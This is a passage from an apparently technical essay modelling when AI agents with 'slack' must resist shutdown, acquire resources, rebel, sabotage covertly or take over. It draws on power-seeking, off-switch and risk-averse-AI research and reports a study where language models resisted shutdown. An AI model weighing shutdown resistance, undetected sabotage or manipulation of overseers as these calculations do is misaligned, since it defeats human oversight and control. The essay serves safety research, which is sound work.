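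|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | no limit | undefined |

In the last row, rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them, so there is no best attainable value and no policy can be within a stated distance of it. A goal whose utility has a ceiling avoids this problem.

Growth also raises the gap for shutdown. At $\gamma=0.99$, a shutdown after 100 steps loses 99% of the best value instead of 37%, so the loss is no longer within a tolerance of 40%. This fits a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

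Constant growth forever is an extreme assumption, though. If growth stops after 100 steps and the reward then stays flat, the equipment raises the value at $\gamma=0.99$ from 100 to about 199, so the gap for acquiring it is about 99 instead of 9,900.

A deadline also keeps the gap finite, even for a machine that doesn't discount. If the task ends after 110 steps, a machine shut down after 100 loses only the reward from the last 10. With 5 steps to go, a machine with a slack of 5 can accept an immediate shutdown. But in an endless task, a machine shut down immediately loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted reward, however long it has been running.

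This works only if reward arrives bit by bit. The archive machine gets nothing for an unfinished archive, so it could lose nearly all its reward if it is interrupted an hour before finishing. The deadline must also be short if resources compound. If reward starts at 1 per step and grows by 1% each step, with no discounting, the total over 100 steps is about 170 instead of 100, but the total over 1,000 steps is about 2.1 million instead of 1,000.

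The machine also has to be confident that the task will end at the deadline. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the task will continue for another 10,000 steps, it expects to lose 100 steps' worth of reward by shutting down at the deadline.

### Successors with the same goal

An agent may lose little from shutdown if something else carries on its work. Suppose the machine's goal is for documents to be scanned, no matter what scans them, and a successor takes over after $T$ steps. If the successor produces a fraction $s$ of the machine's reward per step, the gap becomes

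$$\Delta=(1-s)\,\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.999$, $T=100$ and a successor that is 98% as good, the gap falls from 905 to 18. If the successor is equally good, the gap is zero, and if it is better, even a maximizer will hand over the work.

The result depends on whether the successor shares the goal. If there is a 5% chance that an otherwise equally good successor does nothing the machine values, the gap is 45. The formula doesn't apply to a machine that values only the scanning it does itself, because the successor is worth nothing to that machine and the gap stays at 905.

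Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that offers some indirect evidence. Thirteen language models solved math problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

In a follow-up, DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models that a more capable system would replace them, and the resistance disappeared. The formula predicts this if the models valued getting the problems solved and expected the replacement to solve them. But the resistance also disappeared when the team explained how to comply with the shutdown, so clearer instructions may have been enough.

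## Bounded and unbounded goals

How much an agent can lose by complying also depends on how high its utility can go. A bounded goal has an upper limit on its utility, while the utility of an unbounded goal keeps rising without limit as the agent puts more resources into it.

### A goal that is either achieved or not

Suppose a machine's goal is to make 1,000 paperclips. As with the archive machine, the value of a policy is its chance of success, which can't exceed 1. If the best compliant policy succeeds with probability $p$, the value gap has a limit:

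$$\Delta=V^*-p\le 1-p.$$

At $p=0.999$, the machine can gain at most 0.001, whether it disables its switch, takes over the factory next door or does both.

A maximizer will still act to gain that 0.001, which is why Bostrom's 32-paperclip machine kept testing its paperclips. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains that the machine's only evidence of success comes from sensors and memories that might be faulty, so a sensible machine never becomes completely certain and can always count again. Capping the machine's utility therefore doesn't cap the resources it will seek.

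Slack limits how much certainty the machine has to seek. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure of success and each recount halves the remaining doubt. A maximizer never stops recounting, but a machine with a slack of 0.0001 can stop after four recounts, when the doubt is about 0.00006. With a slack of 0.001, it doesn't have to recount at all. In general, if the slack is at least $1-p$, the machine doesn't have to go beyond compliance, although it still may.

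The maximizer also has no best policy, because one more recount is always slightly better. $V^*$ then has to mean the lowest number that no policy exceeds, which here is 1. No policy reaches 1, but an agent with any positive slack still has many acceptable policies.

### How far away the ceiling is

Many goals can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree. Let $R$ be the resources an agent has for its goal, and let its utility be

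$$U(R)=\frac{R}{R+k}.$$

Utility rises toward a ceiling of 1, and the constant $k$ is the amount of resources at which utility reaches 1/2. An agent that holds $R=1$ when it complies can gain at most $k/(1+k)$ in utility by acquiring more.

| $k$ | Utility when complying | Most that remains to be gained | Lowest acceptable probability of acquiring more, if the agent could gain all of it and has a slack of 0.01 |
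|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9901 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.99 |

All three goals have the same ceiling, but only the agent with $k=0.01$ is already close to it. The agent with $k=1{,}000{,}000$ has nearly everything left to gain, though it would need many millions of units to gain most of it.

Giving an agent more resources brings it closer to its ceiling. An agent that holds $R_0$ can gain at most $k/(R_0+k)$, so with $k=1$ and 99 units it has 0.01 left to gain. With $k=1{,}000{,}000$, the agent would need 99 million units to get equally close.

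### Results that have to last

A goal that is either achieved or not can also have a maximum that is hard to reach. Suppose the 1,000 paperclips must still exist after some number of years. If the machine complies, the collection has a 0.1% chance each year of being lost to fire or theft. If it gathers resources for vaults and guards, the yearly risk falls to one in a million.

| Years the paperclips must last | Chance of success when complying | Chance of success with vaults and guards | Gap |
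|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.9999 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.999 | 0.631 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

If the paperclips have to last forever, the gap depends on whether the machine can keep lowering the risk of losing them. If the risk stays the same every year, however small, the collection is certain to be lost eventually, so vaults and guards make no difference and the gap is zero. But if the machine can start at 0.1% and halve the risk every year, the yearly risks add up to only 0.2%. It then succeeds with probability at least 0.998, while the compliant policy still has no chance.

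A slack of 0.01 can easily cover the value gap for the goal "make 1,000 paperclips by Friday" but be far too small for "make sure there are always 1,000 paperclips."

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Tarsney contrasts "easy to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, with "hard to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible. Suppose a compliant agent gets one of ten outcomes at random. If it likes nine equally and dislikes one, its expected value is 0.9, and it can gain at most 0.1 by not complying. If it likes only one, its expected value is 0.1, and it could gain up to 0.9.

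The two agents also want different kinds of power. Suppose one option lets an agent rule out any one of the ten outcomes, leaving the other nine equally likely, and another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The easy-to-please agent prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which is worth 1 to it, compared with about 0.92 for the other option. The hard-to-please agent prefers to boost its favorite, which is worth 0.25 to it, compared with about 0.11. Tarsney uses a pair of options like this to prove that no measure of power can predict, for every pair of options, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent of either type with a slack of 0.15 could accept either option.

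Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most maximizers, unless they can already expect very good results without it or the drawbacks of seeking it are too great. The first exception often applies to an agent that is easy to please. It applies more widely if the agent has slack, meaning that it accepts results somewhat short of the best, because the results of complying then only have to fall within that margin.

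Even if an agent would be happy with nine of ten possible outcomes, it has a strong incentive to resist shutdown if shutdown is the one it dislikes.

### Linear and logarithmic utility

If utility has no ceiling, the value gap can grow with the amount of resources available. Linear utility, $U(R)=R$, rises by the same amount with each extra unit of resources. Logarithmic utility, $U(R)=\ln R$, also has no ceiling, because every doubling of resources adds the same amount, even though each extra unit adds less than the last.

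The table gives the gap for two kinds of compliant policy. One always leaves the agent with a single unit. The other gets the agent 70% of what is attainable, perhaps because it trades for resources instead of seizing them.

| Most units attainable | Linear, 1 unit when complying | Logarithmic, 1 unit when complying | Linear, 70% when complying | Logarithmic, 70% when complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
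| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.9 | 300 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 13.8 | 300,000 | 0.36 |

If the compliant agent is limited to one unit, any fixed slack $\varepsilon$ becomes too small once the attainable amount passes $1+\varepsilon$ for linear utility or $e^{\varepsilon}$ for logarithmic utility. With a slack of 10, these thresholds are 11 and about 22,000.

Slack measured as a share of the best value grows with that value, but this helps only if what the agent gets by complying grows too. If 1,000 units are attainable and complying gets a linear agent only one, it loses 99.9% of the best value. If complying gets it 70% of whatever is attainable, it always loses 30%, so a slack of 40% is enough. For a logarithmic agent that gets 70%, the gap stays at 0.36, so its slack doesn't need to grow.

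### When the best value is infinite or undefined

As when rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them, a linear agent with unlimited resources may have no acceptable policy, because some other policy is always better by more than the slack. Every instrumental action is then technically forced, but only because there are no policies within the slack that could omit it, so the theory doesn't predict what the agent will do.

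A single gamble can also have infinite value for a linear agent. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays the agent 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible endings adds 1 to the expected number of units ($\tfrac12\times2=1$, $\tfrac14\times4=1$ and so on), so the expected number is infinite.

Any chance of playing the game is worth an infinite amount too. If disabling the switch raises that chance from 1% to 99%, both policies have infinite value, and the gap between them, infinity minus infinity, is undefined. If the game can also bring losses of the same size, even the value of a single policy may be undefined.

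With logarithmic utility, the original game has an expected utility of only about 1.39, but prizes that grow fast enough make it infinite again. If the prizes are $e^2$, $e^4$, $e^8$ and so on, each possible ending adds 1 to the expected utility.

Tarsney avoids these problems by allowing only finitely many outcomes, so utility has a maximum and a minimum, and every policy has a finite value.

### Goals with a small unbounded part

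A goal can be almost entirely bounded and still have no ceiling. Suppose an agent's utility is

$$U(R)=\frac{R}{R+0.01}+\frac{R}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The agent holds one unit when it complies and has a slack of 0.05. If it could acquire 1,000 units, the gap would be about 0.011, nearly all of it from the bounded part. Above roughly 40,000 units, the gap exceeds the slack. At a million units, the gap is about 1.01, and the agent has to acquire them with probability at least 0.95. Making the unbounded part smaller raises the number of units needed for the gap to exceed the slack, but a large enough number still makes it do so.

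A logarithmic term is much less of a problem. If the last term were a millionth of $\ln R$, the gap would exceed 0.05 only if the number of units the agent could acquire had more than 17,000 digits.

### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

Some researchers want to give AI systems a low ceiling on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training them so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, whatever else they turn out to want. Forethought, a research organization, hopes that developers could then pay even an AI with harmful goals to cooperate. Its main example is an AI with the utility function

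$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w},$$

where $w$ is its wealth in dollars. A guaranteed $800 brings this AI within 0.0004 of its ceiling.

Suppose an AI thinks that rebelling has a 50% chance of winning it almost unlimited wealth and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is only a 51% chance that its developers will pay what they promised. Rebelling is worth about 0.5, and an offer of $x$ dollars is worth $0.51(1-e^{-0.01x})$. An offer of $394 is just enough to make cooperation the better choice and reduce the gap for rebelling to zero. To cooperate, an AI with linear utility would need an offer of more than 98% of what it could win by rebelling.

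An AI with some slack would accept less. With a slack of 0.01, $324 is enough. If payment and successful rebellion are equally likely, no offer would make a maximizer cooperate, but $392 would bring the gap within a slack of 0.01.

Forethought also likes this function because the AI takes the same gambles however rich it is. That is true of a maximizer, but a near-maximizer's behavior can change as it gets richer. Suppose the AI already has $500 that it would keep even if its rebellion failed. With no further payment on offer, rebelling is still its best option, but the value gap between rebelling and complying is only about 0.003. That is within a slack of 0.01, so the AI can comply.

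The proposal needs a ceiling on utility. Forethought points out that without one, some prize would always be large enough to make a maximizer rebel, however generous the offer and however small the rebellion's chance of success. But a ceiling that is too easy to reach can make petty theft more attractive than cooperation. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. In Forethought's main example the AI cooperates. If the 0.01 in its utility function were 0.1, theft would be worth about 0.63 and cooperation only 0.51. The AI would have little interest in taking over the world, but a slack of 0.1 wouldn't cover the gap of about 0.12 between theft and cooperation.

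The function has a ceiling but no floor, so the AI also cares enormously about avoiding disasters. In another of Forethought's examples, the AI wants blue paperclips, hates red ones, and can make one blue paperclip per dollar. There is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent it, so rebelling with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20% but gives the AI a 51% chance of being paid enough to make 394 blue paperclips, which would offset the red ones. The chance of a catastrophe with no blue paperclips is then 9.8%, just below the 10% risk from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

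However, a small drop in the chance of payment, from 51% to 49%, would make the AI prefer to rebel. The gap would then be about 1.9 million, on a scale where having no paperclips is worth 0 and the ceiling is 1, so a slack of 0.01, or even 1,000, would make almost no difference. A low ceiling therefore keeps the gap small only if compliance doesn't expose the agent to outcomes far below zero.

Forethought is less worried that an AI would seize control just to make the distant future more predictable. In its example, allowing for this motive raises the necessary payment from the cost of 392.95 paperclips to that of 393.18.

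Training may not produce a ceiling. In practice, developers can train an AI only on small gambles, so they have to hope that its caution carries over to much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. The model's caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes, which Forethought describes as early support for the idea.

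Even if an AI behaves perfectly in small gambles, its utility function may still have a small unbounded part. Suppose each dollar adds an extra billionth to the AI's utility. For amounts below $1,000, this adds at most a millionth, which would almost never affect a choice. But a 50% chance of a trillion dollars would add 500 to its expected utility, far more than any modest payment could offset.

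### Satisfying cheap preferences

Developers could also look for preferences that an AI already has and that are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the example of an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers can give it the score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Redwood Research compares such preferences to hunger, which can make people steal if they have no honest way to get food but is otherwise harmless.

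Redwood's method for finding the right reward in effect measures how close the AI is to the most it could gain from its easily satisfied preferences. Developers look for a reward that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of getting what it wants most among the things they could easily provide. If getting nothing special is worth 0 and that favorite thing is worth 1, the reward is worth 0.99, so an AI that is sure of getting the reward has at most 0.01 left to gain from these preferences.

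The hardest part may be getting an AI to reveal what it wants. When Redwood tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, offering donations to charity among other things, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Satisfying an AI might also make it lazier. Developers could try to train the laziness away, but Redwood warns that the AI might then get used to its rewards and want more.

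The danger is more serious if the AI also has ambitious goals. Redwood considers an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy part, only the ambitious part still influences most of the AI's choices, although the AI still has a strong reason not to get caught.

Suppose the easily satisfied part of an AI's goal is worth 0.9 and the ambitious part up to 0.1. Cooperation is worth 0.9, so an all-or-nothing takeover attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. But secret sabotage that would achieve the ambitious part, with only a 5% chance that the AI loses everything, is worth 0.95. The value gap between sabotage and cooperation is therefore 0.05, and an AI with a slack of 0.01 has to attempt sabotage with probability at least 0.8.

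## The scale of resources, the chance of success and the cost of trying

An agent that tries to seize resources may fail, and failure may leave it worse off than if it had complied. The value gap for an attempt therefore depends on the chance of success as well as on how much the agent would gain if it succeeded.

Let $q$ be the probability that the attempt succeeds, and $c$ the utility that the agent gives up by trying, whether or not it succeeds. If no other noncompliant policy is better than the attempt, the gap is

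$$\Delta=q\,U(\text{success})+(1-q)\,U(\text{failure})-c-U(\text{compliance}).$$

If the right-hand side is negative, complying is the best policy and the gap is zero. A near-maximizer has to make the attempt, at least sometimes, only if the gap exceeds its slack. Solving $\Delta>\varepsilon$ for $q$ gives

$$q>\frac{U(\text{compliance})+\varepsilon+c-U(\text{failure})}{U(\text{success})-U(\text{failure})}.$$

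$U(\text{compliance})$ is the value of the best compliant policy, so it includes whatever the agent could get by trading, earning wages or growing with permission. Comparing the attempt with sitting idle would overstate the gap.

Suppose an agent ends up with one unit of resources if it complies, a billion if it tries and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. Trying has no other downside. The agent's utility from $R$ units is either the bounded function $R/(R+k)$ or simply $R$.

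| Utility | Slack | Value of complying | Value of success | A maximizer tries if $q$ is above | Slack no longer covers the gap if $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, $k=0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.9901 | 1.0000 | 0.99 | never |
| Bounded, $k=1$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0000 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Bounded, $k=1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | one in a million | 0.01 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | one in a billion | one in a billion |
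| Linear | 1% of the value of success | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | one in a billion | 0.01 |

With $k=0.01$, even certain success adds only 0.0099, which is less than the slack of 0.01, so the attempt is never forced. Slack makes the most difference with $k=1{,}000{,}000$. A maximizer would then gamble everything on a one-in-a-million chance, because it has almost nothing to lose. A slack of 0.01 raises that threshold ten-thousandfold, to about one in a hundred.

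The slack in the last row is a share of what success would be worth. The same share of the best attainable value is much smaller, because that value already accounts for the low chance of success. At odds of one in a million, the linear agent's attempt is worth 1,000 units on average. One percent of that is 10 units and the gap is 999, so the agent has to try with probability at least 0.99. A designer who wants the threshold of 0.01 has to base the slack on what success would be worth, not on the best attainable value.

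An agent is also unlikely to know such small probabilities accurately. If its estimate of $q$ is off by 0.001, a linear agent misjudges the attempt's expected value by a million units. It might comply when its real chance of success is one in 2,000, or launch an attempt that has no chance.

### What happens after a failed attempt

A failed attempt doesn't always cost the agent everything. If nobody notices, the agent may be no worse off than before. It could also end up with something it likes less than having no resources, such as seeing its work undone. For the agent with $k=1$ and a slack of 0.01, the threshold depends heavily on which of these it expects:

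| Result of failure | Utility of failure | Threshold for $q$ if trying is free | Threshold for $q$ if trying costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The agent loses everything | 0 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Something worse | −1 | 0.755 | 0.805 |

Supervisors who catch failed attempts and shut the agent down can therefore raise the threshold from 0.02 to 0.51 without making success any harder, and they also prevent further attempts. If failures go unnoticed and leave the agent no worse off, one attempt with a 2% chance of success adds only 0.01 to its expected utility, which is just within its slack. A plan of fifty such attempts has a 0.64 probability of at least one success, and its gap is about 0.32.

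The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the decision down in much the same way in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in ways nobody intended, with its best alternative. The choice depends on the AI's "ambition", which is how much it wants what success would bring, and its "failure aversion", which is how much it wants to avoid failing. It also depends on "non-rogue satisfaction", which is how good the AI considers the alternative, and "inhibition", which is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way and can include disliking the action itself.

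Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would have to flee abroad and take a new identity. Suppose that life is worth 1 to her, getting caught is worth 0 and her present job is worth 0.6. If every failure leads to her arrest, stealing is worth 0.5 and she keeps her job. But some failures are harmless, because she might not get into the system at all and nobody would know. If half of them are like that, stealing is worth

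$$0.5\times1+0.25\times0.6+0.25\times0=0.65,$$

which is 0.05 more than her job. A maximizer with these utilities steals. An employee with a slack of 0.1 can stay honest, even before counting any scruples about theft.

Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options, and thinks that safety research has focused too much on the extremes of each. People prevent crime both by making it hard and by teaching children that it's wrong. In the formula, better locks lower $q$, better pay raises the value of compliance, and training changes how the AI values the results. Together, these measures have to close the gap completely for a maximizer, but only bring it within the slack for a near-maximizer.

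The comparison also assumes an agent that makes plans, carries them out, considers going rogue and has enough time to use what it gains. Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but may not have time to do it.

### How much there is to gain

Physics seems to allow resource ratios far larger than a billion to one. The Sun emits $3.8\times10^{26}$ watts, about two billion times what reaches Earth. An agent that went from using all the sunlight reaching Earth to using all of the Sun's output would already increase its energy supply by more than the factor in the table.

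Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how far a civilization could spread from the solar system. They assume it can build self-copying machines and automate any task. In their scenario, the civilization dismantles Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, which takes only about 31 years because each new collector helps power the work. It then launches probes directly at every galaxy they can reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that builds more probes when it arrives.

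| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Rocket used to slow down | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed for the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

By their figures for the visible universe, a bright galaxy has around 300 billion stars, so the fastest probes could reach about $10^{21}$ stars.

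These designs seem consistent with known physics, but they are not forecasts. The launch energy is particularly sensitive to the machine's mass. If the machine weighs 500 tons instead of 30 grams, launching the fusion probes takes 11,400 years of solar output instead of six hours. That is still short on an astronomical scale, and the number of reachable galaxies doesn't change.

Not every agent cares about so much matter. For the linear agent, raising the prize from $10^9$ to $10^{21}$ units lowers the threshold from one in a billion to one in $10^{21}$. For the agent with $k=1$, the threshold stays at 0.51, because a billion units already bring it within a billionth of its ceiling. The larger prize matters a great deal to a bounded agent whose ceiling is very far away. With $k=10^{15}$, a billion units are worth only 0.000001, well within a slack of 0.01, so the attempt is never forced.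 But $10^{21}$ units are worth almost 1, so the attempt is forced when its chance of success is above about one in a hundred.

Most of these resources are also billions of years away. An agent that discounts by only one part in a million per year gives a reward in a billion years a weight of less than $10^{-400}$, so for practical purposes its prize includes only resources it can reach much sooner.

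### When an agent leaves a region alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model for testing claims such as that an agent might leave Earth alone because so many resources are available elsewhere. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. More resources can make more actions available, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final states of the regions, and it follows a strategy that maximizes this sum.

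They call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources without using any up, though it may need some to get started. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as went into them.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region. If a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with the agent's best strategy, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region, so taking them is permitted. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* best strategy takes resources from the region, so taking them is forced.

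The agent may care about the region to some degree. Let $d$ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states, and $g$ the improvement that its resources make possible elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that a maximizer has to take resources if $g>d$. At worst, taking them turns the region's best state into its worst, which loses $d$ and gains $g$. The same proof works for a near-maximizer if the net gain also exceeds its slack:

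$$g>d+\varepsilon.$$

Their "Bit Universe" shows how thoroughly a maximizer would strip a region. Each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose a region it doesn't care about has 100 digits, and the other regions contain 100 zeros, each worth 1 once it becomes a one. The agent can convert all 100 zeros by burning every digit in the region it doesn't care about. If it leaves that region alone, it has to burn 50 of the zeros to convert the other 50.

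The gap is therefore 50. An agent with a slack of 5 can forgo converting 5 zeros, so it can spare 10 of the neglected region's digits but must burn the other 90. A maximizer that cares about a region also interferes with it, setting as many of the region's digits to one as it can and burning nearly all the rest, whatever the inhabitants would have preferred.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. They reply that a machine could take the energy available elsewhere and still strip Earth, so it would spare Earth only if Earth's resources weren't worth the effort of getting them. They find this implausible, because each square meter of land receives about $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds about $10^8$ joules in plants and other living matter.

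The reply works for a maximizer, but abundance matters to an agent with slack. Suppose the agent already has a billion units from elsewhere and Earth would add another million. With $k=1{,}000{,}000$, that raises its utility by about 0.000001, so a slack of 0.01 lets it leave Earth alone. A linear agent would gain a million units of utility, which is far more than a slack of 0.01 but only 0.1% of its total. If its slack is instead 1% of the best value, it can leave alone Earth and about nine other regions of the same size.

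Tipler's conclusion still doesn't follow, because an agent that could leave Earth alone may strip it anyway. The calculation also assumes that the agent can get everything else without using Earth's resources. If it needs Earth's mines and factories to build its first probe, the entire billion depends on them, and the value gap between using them and leaving them alone could be enormous.

Trade is another way to leave the inhabitants in place. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a maximizer will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than it would by force. Suppose a linear agent can get 600 million units by trading, or use force and get a billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A maximizer trades if force has less than a 60% chance of success. An agent with a slack of 50 million can still trade when that chance is 65%.

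Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has no chance events, so an agent that takes resources can never fail, and the risk in the trade example has to come from outside the model. Tarsney objects that the model also makes very specific assumptions about regions and how resources move between them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that it can't be used to determine when an agent with limited reasoning ability would start to behave this way. They are confident that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates maximization would strip the same regions if it could work out how. For a near-maximizer, that confidence is justified only where the gain exceeds the slack.

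### Nearly absolute power

In his own account, Tarsney measures power by the range of prospects an agent can bring about, which doesn't require regions or resources. A prospect assigns a probability to each possible outcome. In the simplest case, one position offers every prospect that another does, and more. A maximizer with unknown goals is then more likely to choose the position with more prospects, although it may be indifferent if it has no use for the extra ones.

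Tarsney also compares positions that lead to entirely different outcomes. Choosing freely between two outcomes gives an agent more power than a coin toss between two others. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to take the free choice, but an agent that prefers both results of the toss to either outcome it could choose will take the toss.

Real options are hard to rank in this way, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is an exception, because no position can be better for any maximizer. Small changes in the available probabilities make only small changes in expected utility, so nearly absolute power is almost as good, and Tarsney therefore expects it to tempt most maximizers. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI will do in a world with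 many powerful agents, where even the strongest can't hope for such control.

If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, absolute power is worth 1. In the formula for the gap, the exceptions he allows are a high value for $U(\text{compliance})$ and either a high cost of trying or a low value for failure, though he doesn't put numbers on them. He writes that it would be most interesting to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and failure would be very bad for it. The hard part is justifying assumptions about the agent's goals and the costs it would face.

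One assumption he mentions allows a rough calculation. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the utility of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Complying leads to one particular outcome. If the agent instead tries to gain absolute power, it gets its favorite outcome with probability $q$ and otherwise gets an outcome worth 0.

The best of the nine other outcomes is worth 0.9 on average, so trying for it is worth $0.9q$ on average. Since the utility of the compliant outcome is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that it lies below any number in that range is the number itself. The chance that complying is worse than trying by more than the slack is therefore about $0.9q-\varepsilon$:

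| Chance of success $q$ | Share of maximizers that try | Share forced to try, slack 0.01 | Share forced to try, slack 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 89% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 44% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 17% | 8% |

Even a slack of 0.1 does little to reduce the share of agents that try when success is certain, but when success is unlikely, more than half of the agents that would otherwise have tried no longer need to. Nobody knows whether the goals of real AI systems are anything like the ones assumed here, and a different spread of utilities could change the figures a lot.

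The first row resembles a case that Carlsmith thinks has shaped much of the classic literature, in which a superintelligent AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little risk of failure and can probably find a method that its inhibitions allow, so its decision depends only on comparing ambition with satisfaction. Carlsmith notes that the AI then needs to see only *some* instrumental value in ruling the world, compared with its best alternative. A near-maximizer would need to see a gain larger than its slack, so the agent with $k=0.01$ could still be free to decline a takeover that carried no risk.

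An agent can sometimes have great power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, so none could gain anything by seizing the phone to place the order.

### When the overseer knows better

Complying can also be worth more than resisting because the person at the switch knows something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and only the human knows what the plan is worth to her.

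Suppose the plan is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Going ahead without asking is worth $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$. If the robot defers to a human who always decides correctly, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the plan might be either good or bad.

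The value gap for bypassing the human is then zero, and slack has the opposite of its usual effect. A maximizer has to defer, but a robot with a slack of 0.5 could accept the loss of 0.4 and go ahead without asking.

People make mistakes, which lowers the value of deferring. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $m$, whatever the plan is worth, deferring is worth $0.8-1.2m$. For a robot with a slack of 0.1, this gives:

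| Chance that the human is wrong | Value of deferring | Value of going ahead | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Defer with probability at least 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.4 | Defer with probability at least 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Go ahead with probability at least 0.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of people, who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They still reach a similar conclusion, that the robot defers when it is unsure enough of what the human wants and the human is reliable enough. They wouldn't give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, because the car knows better than the toddler what it is supposed to do.

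A robot that is certain of the plan's value has nothing to learn from the human. A maximizer in this position defers only to someone who never makes a mistake, but a robot with slack can tolerate some mistakes. If the plan is certainly worth 1 and the human wrongly stops it 5% of the time, deferring loses 0.05 on average, which a robot with a slack of 0.1 can accept.

Later work focuses on what the human and the robot each know. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's ignorance as a chance move that sets the value of the plan and whose result only the human sees. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that an earlier reformulation of this kind was artificial, and allows for people who have limited rationality and can't compare some of their options.

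All of this depends on the robot sharing the human's aims. The archive machine doesn't share them, so it would treat a supervisor's attempt to switch it off the same way as a power cut.

Even an agent with benevolent aims may resist oversight if it is sure it already knows best. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent whose goal is the total welfare of humanity. Killing everyone would defeat that goal, but the agent might manipulate the few people who can override it, and the harm to them would barely reduce the total. Clark writes that whether it does so depends on "a price comparison".

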